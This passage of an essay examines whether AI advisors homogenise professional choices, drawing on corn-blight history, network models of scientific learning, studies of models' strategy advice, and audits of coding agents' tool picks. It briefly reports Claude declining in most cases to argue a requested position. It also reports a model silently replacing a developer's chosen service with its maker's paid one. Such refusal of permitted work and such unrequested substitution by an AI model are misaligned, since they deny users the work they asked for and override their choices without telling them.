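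Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, object to the usual account, in which careless breeders caused a catastrophe. They see the epidemic as an unlucky result of an advance that made seed production more efficient. Bruns blames over-reliance on one cytoplasm, and notes that scientists had found the new strain in the Philippines in 1961. Breeders probably could not have known how much damage it would do in Iowa, but they could have limited the damage by using several cytoplasms, without knowing which disease was coming. Suppose any given cytoplasm has a 1% chance each year of failing and destroying 15% of its growers' crop. The average loss is 0.15% a year whether all farmers use one cytoplasm or are split equally among ten. But with one, the country loses 15% of its corn about once a century, while with ten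 it loses 1.5% about once a decade. If anything, this calculation understates the danger of relying on one cytoplasm, because a fungus spreads faster when every field can host it.

### How sharing evidence can mislead a group

Like farmers choosing seed, scientists choosing a method can learn from each other's results. In the quality circle example of informational cascades, managers went wrong because they saw only each other's decisions. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group can go wrong even when everyone reports results honestly and reasons from them correctly.

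Zollman adapted a model by the economists Bala and Goyal in which scientists know how well an old method works, but not whether a new one is better or worse. In each round, every scientist uses the method that looks better to her and shows the results to the colleagues she is linked to. They all then update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Using the old method gives no information about the new one, so if everyone comes to prefer the old method at the same time, the tests stop and the group can never find out whether it was wrong.

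In a small example, an old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures 60%, but Ann, Bob and Carol know only that it cures either 60% or 40%. Each cure therefore multiplies their odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. All three start out thinking it is probably better, and each gives it to five patients.

| Scientist | Belief at the start | Patients cured | Belief if all three share results | Belief if Ann and Carol share only with Bob |
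|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 1 of 5 | 31% | 23% |
| Bob | 67% | 2 of 5 | 37% | 37% |
| Carol | 75% | 3 of 5 | 47% | 75% |

When all three share results, they have seen six cures and nine failures. Their estimates all fall below 50%, and they go back to the old treatment for good. In the other arrangement, Carol never hears about Ann's patients, so she keeps using the new treatment. If at least four of her next five patients recover, Bob will start using it again, and Ann will then see his results. With these starting beliefs, the fully connected group gives up the better treatment after one round 9.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the group that communicates through Bob.

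In Zollman's simulations, well-connected groups settled on an answer sooner but were more often wrong. A second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), found that stubbornness can protect a well-connected group from this error, because some members keep testing an unpopular method. But if the members of a poorly connected group are too stubborn, they may take an extremely long time to agree. Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

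Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Limiting communication helped only when learning was hard because the group was small, the two methods were nearly equal and each round produced little data. Zollman had used success rates that differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. With easier problems, well-connected groups were about as reliable as the others and reached a conclusion faster. More data per round also reduces the risk in the small example. If Ann, Bob and Carol each treat 50 patients before comparing notes, the chance that all three give up after the first round drops from 9.5% to about 0.3%.

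This makes Zollman's result a poor general argument for keeping scientists apart. But the conditions under which it holds are not unusual. Many specialist fields have only a handful of groups that could test a new method, and each may publish one study a year.

### Simulated problem solvers and real ones

Many professional problems have far more than two possible answers. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated 100 people working on a problem with 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on five of the others, so a person could reach a fairly good solution that no single change would improve, even though changing several choices together would produce a much better one. In each round, a person copied any neighbour who was doing better. If no neighbour was, the person tried changing one choice and kept the change if it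 helped.

When everyone could see everyone else's solutions, average performance rose quickly and then stalled, because the whole group had copied the same decent solution. Groups ended up with a better result when information travelled slowly, because people had time to improve different solutions before a good one reached them. Slow communication had no such advantage on simple problems, where small improvements always lead to the best answer.

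Real people do not follow that copying rule. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 searched a map for oil and could see what some of the others had found. Groups in which information travelled quickly did better, even though the map was designed with the features that were supposed to favour slow networks. Mason and Watts attributed this to how people balanced copying against exploring, which varied with the network.

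The experiment is good evidence against assuming that faster communication makes people copy too much, but it is less informative about AI advisors. Each player saw the results of just three others, and the networks differed only in how those links were arranged. The 16 players never all received the same suggestion. They also saw new scores after each round, whereas a model without access to new documents gives recommendations that don't reflect how its earlier ones turned out. Members of a profession that relies on such a model could converge as quickly as people in a fully connected network without pooling any new evidence.

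### When the leader's lead is what makes it worth choosing

So far the quality of each option has been fixed, but an option often improves as more people choose it. The economist Brian Arthur studied this case in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two types of user arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Each type initially prefers a different technology, but a technology becomes more valuable with every user who chooses it.

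Suppose the technologies are two databases, A and B. A is worth 10 points to a web developer and B is worth 8. To a data analyst, A is worth 8 and B is worth 11. Each existing user of a database adds one point to its value. Web developers and data analysts are equally common, so B would be the better choice if everyone had to use the same database. Here is one possible sequence of choices.

| Arrival | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead |
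|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2. Developer | 11 | 8 | A | 2 |
| 3. Analyst | 10 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 4. Developer | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5. Developer | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 6. Developer | 14 | 9 | A | 4 |
| 7. Analyst | 13 | 12 | A | 5 |

The seventh user would have chosen B at the start but now does better with A, and so does everyone who comes later. Database A locks in once it leads by four users, and B once it leads by three. Before that, each new user is equally likely to favour either one, so A wins 3 times in 7, or 43% of the time, although B is better overall. Suppose an AI advisor recommends A by default, and the first two users follow it whatever their needs. A's chance of winning rises to 5 in 7, or 71%, even if the advisor makes no further recommendations.

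Economists disagree about how often inferior technologies win in this way. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis attacked the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, by showing that the evidence for a better layout was weak. They also pointed out that the owner of a better product can pay people to switch. Pioneer did something like this with its free seed. That argument is weaker where nobody owns the alternative, as with a statistical method or free software.

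Hybrid corn also had some increasing returns. Sutch argues that adoption was hard to reverse once farmers had bought the fertiliser equipment and tractors that went with it. Seed companies used their growing sales to pay for research, which kept widening the gap between hybrids and open-pollinated corn. Hybrids were therefore better in 1960 partly because they were popular, and nobody can tell from the yields how good open-pollinated corn might have become with the same investment.

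### Which professional choices are exposed

Agreement does the most harm when a problem is hard enough for early evidence to mislead, feedback is scarce, switching back is difficult, and the agreed option has a weakness that can affect all its users at once. Professional choices differ a lot on these points, even within one job. If an AI advisor steers every developer to the same charting library, each of them sees within the hour whether the charts come out right and can replace the library fairly easily if they don't, so agreement mostly saves them time. If it steers them all to the same encryption library, a flaw could go unnoticed for years and then expose all their products in the same week.

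Research methods pose a different problem, because people can compare an unpopular method with a popular one only if somebody keeps using the unpopular one. Iowa's farmers kept growing some of their old corn while they tested the new, so they could compare the two when a drought came. A method that AI advisors never suggest may not get that comparison. Few people will publish results with it, and the next model will then have little new text showing that it works.

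## Business strategy: do models recommend what is fashionable?

A company that builds the wrong factory may not find out for years, can't easily undo the decision and never sees how the alternative would have turned out. Uniform advice could therefore do more harm in strategy than in most other professional choices. Researchers have had mixed results from asking models to choose between strategies, putting them in charge of a simulated company, and giving real business owners a model to consult.

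### The "trendslop" study

The best-known evidence comes from Romasanta, Thomas and Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026). They use "trendslop" for models' tendency to recommend fashionable ideas over solutions that fit the case. They gave seven models seven either-or choices. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, the choices were whether a company should explore new opportunities or exploit its existing business, centralise or decentralise, plan for the short or the long term, compete or collaborate, innovate radically or incrementally, differentiate its products or sell them as commodities, and automate work or use technology to augment its workers.

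Almost all the models preferred differentiation, augmentation and the long term. Seven either-or choices allow 128 combinations, but only 16 remain if three of the choices are the same for every company. The models differed noticeably only on exploration, which ChatGPT tended to favour, while others leaned towards exploiting the existing business. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the researchers had expected the answers to vary more if the models were responding to the details of each situation.

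Rogelberg reports that the study covered 15,000 simulations and scenarios, and that the researchers varied the wording of the question and the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate. The models often kept a strong preference even when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for the pros and cons of each option. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen summary, detailed descriptions of the company weakened the preferences only modestly.

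When the models did not have to choose, they often recommended both options. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary treats this as a trap, because hybrid strategies are risky and leave priorities unclear. That warning seems fair for a company trying to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive, but it is less fair for automation and augmentation, since a company can automate its invoices and still give its designers better tools.

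### Whether a consistent answer is a fashionable one

The study is good evidence that models share defaults in strategy, but weaker evidence that those defaults are bad advice or come from fashion.

Suppose that 60% of companies would do better to differentiate and 40% to compete on price, and that a model knows nothing about the company asking. Its best policy is to recommend differentiation every time, which is right in 60% of cases. Recommending it only 60% of the time, to match the proportions, would be right in just 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a sensible advisor who knew as little would also give every company the same answer. But nobody knows the real proportion, and if most companies would do better competing on price, always recommending differentiation would be a serious fault.

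The trials with company details are a better test, but they have no established correct answers. Knowing that a company is a conglomerate, for example, is not enough to decide whether it should compete on price. A modest shift in the advice could be far too small or about right, depending on how much the details should have changed it. Researchers could use cases on which experienced strategists agree, and count how often a model picks the popular option when that option is wrong.

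The labels may also have affected the answers. "Commoditization" usually means something that happens to a company, when customers stop seeing any difference between its product and a rival's and buy the cheaper one. Few managers would choose it under that name, though many run successful businesses by keeping costs and prices low. The models may have been responding to the word more than the strategy. Changing only the label, to "low-cost producer," would test this. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control in its test of salary estimates, where only the job title changes. If the label explained the result, managers who describe their business in plain terms would have less to worry about.

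Romasanta and colleagues attribute the preferences to the training corpus, in which words like "augmentation" have pleasant associations and words like "hierarchy" do not. *Mean Articulation Machines* similarly argues that because training gives most weight to frequent patterns, models are very good at expressing what people have typically written about a subject. This is plausible, but the argument is conceptual, and the trendslop study did not trace any preference to particular text. Parikh's census of one-word answers gives some reason for doubt, since word frequency was a poor guide to the answers models gave most often. Preference tuning could produce the same pattern if raters like advice that sounds humane and far-sighted.

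Some of these preferences may not be fashions in the way that quality circles were. Business schools have taught differentiation as one of the main strategies since the early 1980s, so a model's recommendation of it may reflect forty years of text. The preference for augmenting workers with AI is more likely to be a recent fashion. Repeating the study on models with different training cutoffs would help show which preferences change over time.

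The most important gap is the lack of a human comparison. Levina and her co-authors liken the models to a new MBA or junior consultant "parroting what's popular rather than what's right". If human advisors do the same, AI has mainly made conventional advice cheaper. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, remarks that companies used to pay a consulting fee for this sort of consensus and now get it free. But free advice also reaches small companies that never hired consultants and used to make up their own minds, so it could narrow the range of strategies even if it is no more conventional than a consultant's.

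### Tests in which circumstances changed the answer

*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small replication, casts doubt on the idea that models ignore context. It tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the choices, with three versions of the prompt. Each combination of model, choice and prompt had only about ten of the 240 runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But describing a specific organisation could completely reverse GPT-4o's advice. It also made the model more decisive, with 98% of its answers classed as direct, compared with 72% for a generic company. Claude was about as sensitive to context as GPT-4o.

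The two models differed more when the prompt told them to argue against their usual preference. Claude failed to comply in 75% of cases and GPT-4o in 27.5%. Claude kept framing its advice around collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition.

The reversal is compatible with a small average effect of context. The average can be small because every description shifts the answer slightly, or because most descriptions do nothing and a few reverse it. The replication suggests the second, with the answer changing only when the description passes some threshold. A manager who writes "we are a mid-sized manufacturer" might then get the default, while one who explains that customers buy only on price might get the opposite.

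Models from different companies also disagree about some large questions. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) asked five models about ethics, profit and sustainable supply chains. All five strongly agreed that social responsibility is compatible with profitability, but they disagreed about whether a company should put its shareholders first. Claude strongly rejected the idea, while LLaMA and DeepSeek accepted it. Describing the company's culture in the prompt changed the answers substantially.

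Neely reports a much larger test, in which Cody Collier collected nearly 128,000 answers from 65 models to everyday questions. Asked where to invest $10,000, the models recommended an index fund in 98% of the answers that named an investment. Here too, specific details about the person's situation changed the advice.

Many financial economists would also suggest an index fund to an ordinary saver, and savers lose little when their neighbours get the same advice. But companies compete with each other, so if two furniture makers are both told to differentiate by using sustainable materials, neither will stand out.

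### Eight years at a battery company

When asked an either-or question, a model can endorse the long term without giving up any of this year's profit. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) made the choice costly by having 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation.

The player manages a fictional battery maker for up to eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer type, the supercapacitor, about 20%. Each year the player enters 14 numbers to forecast sales, set prices and divide a research budget among five kinds of improvement for each technology.

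The research budget can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a higher forecast allows more research but raises the player's risk of being fired. The company fires a player whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, or stay more than 20% short for over three years. It also fires anyone who loses money three years in a row.

Around the fourth year, foreign competition depresses sales of the old battery almost regardless of what the player does. The supercapacitor needs several years of concentrated research before many customers want it, and then its sales can grow very fast. A player who ignores it can make a good profit but ends up with a weaker company, while one who invests too heavily in it at the start runs out of money. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while investing modestly in the new one from early on.

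When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win the game, four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching materials. So the researchers renamed the company, the technologies and the customers, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models could give useful advice when asked about the game under its new name.

The score combines total profit (P), total revenue (R) and the final year's revenue from supercapacitors (E), which R leaves out to avoid counting it twice. Allen and McDonald rescaled each measure so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1, then took the average:

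score = ⅓ × [(P − Pmin)/(Pmax − Pmin) + (R − Rmin)/(Rmax − Rmin) + (E − Emin)/(Emax − Emin)]

The equal weights are a judgment, and they affect who wins. Here are two invented runs, with each measure already rescaled.

| Run | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Score with equal weights | Score if profit counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

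Allen and McDonald compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university between 2018 and 2025. The oldest models, such as GPT-3.5, did much worse than the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the student average. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models from later, in the middle and end of 2025, scored below both the earlier models and the average student. They tended to make good profits but took in little revenue, especially from supercapacitors. GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new technology because of its long lead times and poor fit with the current market. Pausing research is appealing in the short term because research spending can be up to 3% of sales, while the average student's profit was less than 5% of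 sales (about $62 million on $1.3 billion).

### How much the battery results show

The later models may have been pursuing a different goal, since the standard prompt asked for strategic decisions without naming an objective and could reasonably be read as asking them to maximise profit. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. Models such as o3-mini did much worse than before, because they overspent on the new technology and soon lost their jobs. The lack of a stated objective therefore explains only part of the later models' poor performance.

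The rules about firing also affected the ranking. The winning model, o3-mini, often succeeded through careful pricing that kept it employed, and in many runs it put very little into supercapacitors. In an easier version, where the company never fires anyone, o3-mini did noticeably worse and GPT-5.2 came first. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was among the newest models in the study, so it was doubtful even then that models were steadily getting worse at strategy. In the easier version, most of the other leading models still made high profits and neglected the new technology.

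The comparison also favors the students. They were taking a course that covered exploration, exploitation and disruption, which probably prepared them to expect a new technology to overtake an old one, as it can in this game. One of the simulation's designers was Clayton Christensen, whose theory of disruptive innovation describes how established companies fail by neglecting such technologies. Outside the game, many new technologies take years of research and never find a market, and a player who avoided those would look wise. Disruption is also one of the most popular ideas in modern management, so the benchmark may partly reward agreement with a fashion.

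### What models endorse and what they pay for

Both studies tested GPT-5. The models in the trendslop study favored the long term, and ChatGPT leaned towards exploring new opportunities. In the other study, GPT-5 had a limited budget and stopped investing in the opportunity that would take longest to pay off. So a model's answers to either-or questions seem to be a poor guide to how it will spend money. But the tasks differed in many other ways, including how much data the models were given. A direct test would ask the same model separately for advice and for a budget for the same company.

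The two mistakes would also affect a profession differently. A preference for popular ideas would push companies towards whatever business writers currently admire. The mistake in the battery game was to favour the existing business, and if every battery maker relied on GPT-5, the old technology might last longer than it should. That would be entrenchment, though not because the advice was fashionable. However, different models played quite differently, and changing the stated goal changed their ranking. The simulation is weaker evidence than the either-or questions that all models share one strategy.

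Allen and McDonald tested no models released after December 2025, so their results can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would play. Two benchmarks from June 2026 use harder versions of the task. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated start-up for 500 days, using 34 software tools and a company database to learn the state of the business. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), a model divides resources among business units while four other agents, playing senior executives with different information and priorities, give it conflicting recommendations.

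Both are designed to measure how well a model manages, not whether many companies using the same model would make the same moves. To measure narrowing, researchers would have to let several companies compete in one market, some sharing a model and some not. The simulations Allen and McDonald suggest, in which models compete with each other, would be a good place to start.

### What advice did to real businesses

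The most informative field experiment is now rather old. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with 640 small business owners recruited in Kenya in 2023, including poultry farmers, fast-food sellers and internet café owners. Roughly half got a GPT-4 business assistant on WhatsApp. Its instructions described the kind of business it would be advising, so that it might suggest an informal savings group where an ordinary chatbot would suggest venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five practical suggestions. The control group got a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used.

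The researchers found no clear average effect on revenue and profit, but the effect differed between stronger and weaker businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss, and its 95% confidence interval in the working paper just includes zero.

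Both groups asked similar questions and received similar suggestions. The advice also influenced what they did. Otis and colleagues compared the assistant's answers with the owners' later descriptions of changes to their businesses. A word in the assistant's answers to an owner was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in that owner's description, after allowing for the words in the owner's questions. This is better evidence than the trendslop study or the battery simulation, because it shows people acting on the advice.

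The difference lay in which suggestions they carried out. In the control group, 39% of the weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when they described their changes, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Cutting prices or buying advertisements reduces profit unless sales rise enough to compensate. The stronger owners more often described specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories or finding another source of power for blackouts. Their descriptions contained 20% more uncommon words than those of similar owners without the assistant.

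The advice was fairly varied. The assistant produced 4,207 different suggestions, and the most common, "Community Engagement", appeared 59 times, less than 1.5% of the total, though some of the others were probably the same idea in different words. Real questions from a milk seller and a car wash contain much more context than a bare choice between two strategies. But the weaker owners still converged on the same few changes, while the stronger ones seem to have become more varied. The same advisor may therefore narrow practice in one part of a profession and broaden it in another, and a study of the advice alone would miss both effects.

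In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues conclude that the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out generic or misleading advice. That fits the pattern, but the text analysis was exploratory, and other explanations are possible. For example, struggling owners may have chosen discounts because they had less money for ambitious changes and a discount requires no equipment. The experiment also didn't test whether a human mentor would have done better, because the control group received only a written guide.

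Experienced professionals can also have trouble filtering advice. Allen and McDonald describe a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which GPT-4 improved their work on many tasks. But on a business case that required making sense of messy company data, the share who gave the right advice was 19 percentage points lower among those who had GPT-4. Their write-ups still received higher marks for quality, so a manager who judged the advice by how well it was argued would have been more likely to accept the wrong answer.

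Newer experiments have mostly tested other uses of AI. *Mapping AI into Production* gave some of 515 fast-growing start-ups information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the others, especially in product development and strategy. This shows that companies readily respond to other companies' examples, but the experiment did not test advice from AI. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI system scored 67.6% on their business plans, compared with 60.5% for a control group. The result needs repeating because the study had only 52 students and the p-value was 0.047. The study also tested AI as a way to practise a skill rather than as a source of advice.

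The Kenyan businesses were also spread across the country, so few of the owners with the assistant were likely to be competitors. An owner who cuts prices alone may win customers from the shop next door, but if every shop on the street asks the same assistant and cuts prices in the same month, each may keep roughly the same customers and earn less from them.

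## Software tools: what coding models choose when nobody names one

The Kenyan business owners had to carry out the assistant's suggestions themselves, and they used only some of them. A coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) acts on its own suggestions. If a developer types "add a database" without naming one, the agent can choose one, install it and write code that depends on it before the developer has looked at any alternatives.

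Many of these choices are between libraries or frameworks. A library is ready-made code that a program calls to do a particular job, such as drawing a chart. A framework provides the basic structure of a whole program, and the developer fills in the parts. Replacing a charting library may take an afternoon if only a few files use it. But a framework determines how the files fit together, how pages get their data and which other tools will work, so replacing one can mean rewriting most of the program. The first choices in a project are therefore the hardest to reverse, and developers often make them when they know least about what the project will need.

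### Older models and established libraries

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 small Python tasks. The prompt required an outside library but didn't specify one. All eight models used the same three libraries most often: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks did not use NumPy, but models used it in answers to 192 of those tasks. In up to 45% of the tasks where a given model used NumPy, the reference solution did not.

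This is weak evidence of harm. A reference solution is only one good answer, and using NumPy unnecessarily does little damage to most programs. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions to the same tasks. Twist and colleagues consider that range small, given that thousands of Python libraries are in wide use. The models may have relied more heavily than the reference solutions on the top few libraries.

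Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five new projects. For a web server, 88% of the answers used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which was released in 2018 and was gaining popularity much faster. The models used pandas in 58% of the small tasks and never used Polars, a newer library that does much the same work. The researchers measured how fast a library was gaining popularity by how quickly it collected stars, a kind of public bookmark on the code-hosting site GitHub. A merely fashionable library would also collect stars quickly, so the comparison shows that these models favoured established libraries over rising ones, but not that the rising ones were better.

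The test of programming languages gives better evidence of whether models choose tools on merit. It used five projects, including a high-speed trading platform, for which Python is a doubtful choice, mostly because it runs slowly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

When the researchers asked the same models to rank languages for these projects, the models seldom ranked Python high, and some left it out. In 33 of the 40 combinations (83%), the model's top recommendation differed from the language it mostly used. Some of this mismatch may be reasonable, since a request for "initial code" could call for a quick Python prototype. GPT-5 showed a similar gap between advice and action in business strategy.

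### When the popular tool works better with AI

Models write better code in popular languages, so a developer might choose a popular language even if the model never recommended anything. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, measured this difference by giving five models 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. The title refers to the saying that the rich get richer.

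The most successful model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt in Python, 71.2% in Rust, 24.3% in Erlang and 20.8% in Racket. Of the 720 hardest puzzles, it solved 426 in Python and 33 in Erlang. Most of the failures in Erlang and Racket were programs that broke the language's rules and would not run.

The penalty isn't proportional to a language's popularity. GitHub has about a fifth as many well-known projects in Rust as in Python, and DeepSeek-V3 was only 9 points worse in Rust. Erlang has under 1% as many as Python, and the gap was 56 points. A weaker model, Qwen3-Turbo, scored 37% in Python and 2% in Rust. So models may need some minimum amount of text to write a language well, and better models may need less. If so, the disadvantage should shrink first for moderately popular languages and last longest for the rarest.

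The puzzle test was also harsh, because the models got one attempt and never saw the error message. Gu and colleagues allowed corrections when they tested frameworks. They asked three commercial coding tools to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a cinema booking system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter only pasted error messages back into the chat. Combinations built on Spring, Express or Django usually worked within three attempts. Those that paired Svelte with FastAPI or SolidJS with Actix often needed more than five, or never worked. In a separate set of tasks, mainstream tools took one or two rounds of correction and niche ones often took five to ten.

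Current popularity doesn't fully explain these results either. FastAPI had slightly more GitHub stars than Django, but it is much younger, so programmers have had less time to write about it. This fits the idea that models do best with whatever has the most accumulated text, although the Svelte half of the combination may have caused some of the trouble.

Gu and colleagues call the extra work a productivity tax on niche tools. This tax would work like the increasing returns in Brian Arthur's model. If more people use Django, they publish more Django code, later models learn it better, and still more people use it. The experiments measured only one step of that loop, at one point in time, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of AI from the advantages popular tools already had.

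### Which company's service the code calls

Programs often rely on company-run services, such as file storage or speech recognition, that may charge for each use. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) began *The Invisible Hand* after one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free tool for recognising speech. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech service instead.

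They then tested seven models on 30 kinds of task and measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets an equal share and approaches 1 as a single provider takes everything. The median was 0.80. Ten providers would have that index if one had 90% and the other nine split the rest evenly. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google. DeepSeek has no obvious reason to promote Google, so companies favoring their own products can't be the whole explanation.

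Market share doesn't explain the models' choices either. Amazon had 32% of the cloud computing market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%, but over 30% of the cloud hosting code written by the seven models used Amazon and only 2% used Azure. Market share usually reflects what companies spend, and large corporate contracts may leave little trace in public code. Even so, Azure's 2% is far too low to describe the models as copying the market.

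When the developer's code already used a particular service, the models replaced it with another provider's in 2% of cases, most often while fixing bugs or translating the code into another language. In a user test, 87% of participants did not notice the change and accepted the code.

In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own makers' services. They used 20 tasks that several providers' services could handle, and compared ten models from companies with ties to such services with three models from companies without such ties. They measured bias as how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose a service tied to its maker than the three unconnected models did. Six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias when writing a single piece of code, up to 18.8 points. When agents built a ten-file project, the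 bias reached 39.2 points.

In the most extreme case, an agent that used its maker's service in the first file also used its maker's services in 90.3% of later files, although those files did unrelated jobs that other providers' services could have handled. Catal and colleagues treat this as a path to lock-in. But a model that favours Google in every file would score highly on this measure even if the first file had no influence on the later ones. A developer may also like having one account and one bill.

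Bias of this kind would narrow the options of each company's customers without necessarily narrowing the market. If Google's models favour Google and Amazon's favour Amazon, the two companies' customers end up with different software.

### How old the tested models are

Zhang and colleagues tested only models released in 2024 or earlier. So did Twist and colleagues, who tested eight models, although their paper appeared at a conference in July 2026. Gu and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and their framework tests included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Apart from Catal and colleagues' results, this evidence mostly describes models several generations behind those of late 2026, and newer agents make noticeably different choices.

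### What Claude Code picked in February and July 2026

In February 2026, Ong and Vikati tested Anthropic's coding agent with three models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 (*What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, 2026). They set up four small new projects and asked questions such as "how do i deploy this?", covering 20 kinds of tool and never naming a product. They reset the project after each question. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

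A few products got almost all the picks in their categories. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests whenever the code changes, got 94%. Stripe got 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui, a collection of ready-made buttons and forms, got 90%. Redux, long the best-known tool for tracking data in React web applications, got none. Claude Code mentioned Redux 23 times but usually chose Zustand, a newer rival.

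Amplifying, which published that audit, repeated the questions with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and reported the results in July in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. The most often chosen tool changed in six of the 19 categories it compared.

| Job | Leader in February | Leader with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests automatically | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
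| Buttons and forms | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Tracking data in a web application | Zustand, 65% | TanStack Query, 53% |
| Keeping copies of data for quick reuse (caching) | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |

Fable 5 chose shadcn/ui all 11 times in one project and a rival called Mantine all 10 times in the other, so a developer starting either kind of project would have received the same answer every time. When the two projects are combined, the fall of shadcn/ui looks like a gain in variety, with the effective number of options rising from about 1.2 to 2.0 by the usual formula. The leading choice depended on the project for 13 of the 20 kinds of tool, so combined percentages can make the advice look more varied than it is for any one developer.

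Some changes in the leading tool are also less meaningful than they seem. The totals for database libraries and background jobs combine Python tools with JavaScript tools that never compete with them. The February figures combine three models, while the July figures come from one model and are often based on 20 to 60 answers.

Amplifying, which published these results, sells private versions of the benchmark to companies that make developer tools, along with advice on getting models to pick their products. It therefore benefits if those companies believe that AI agents decide which tools survive. This is a reason to treat its interpretations with care, though the counts are fairly easy to check. Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether Claude Code picks a tool because it is good or because it is common in the training data. The audits record only what the agent picks, so the spread of GitHub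 Copilot is a better place to look for effects on what developers adopt.

### Custom code as a default

Fable 5's most common choice was to write the feature itself instead of using a product. It did this in 21.4% of its picks, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. For caching, the share rose from zero to 57%.

One reason is that an agent can write code at once but has to wait for a person to sign up for a service. In one project, Fable 5 wrote its own login system instead of using a service called Supabase, with the explanation that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". Many of these decisions are also provisional. All 16 of the caches that Fable 5 wrote came with a note naming Redis as the replacement if the project outgrew them. Redis could therefore still gain customers as their projects grow, even if models usually choose something else first.

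If one model writes custom login code for thousands of projects, it may repeat the same mistake in many of them, even though each project has its own code. Fable 5 wrote its own code in 64% of its answers about logins, where mistakes can be serious. The maintainers of a shared library can publish one correction for everyone, but each owner of custom code has to find the flaw separately. Counting libraries would not reveal that these projects had anything in common, just as counting corn hybrids missed their shared cytoplasm in 1970. Nobody in these audits checked whether the custom code shared flaws, so this is only a possibility for now.

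### A different agent, a different set of tools

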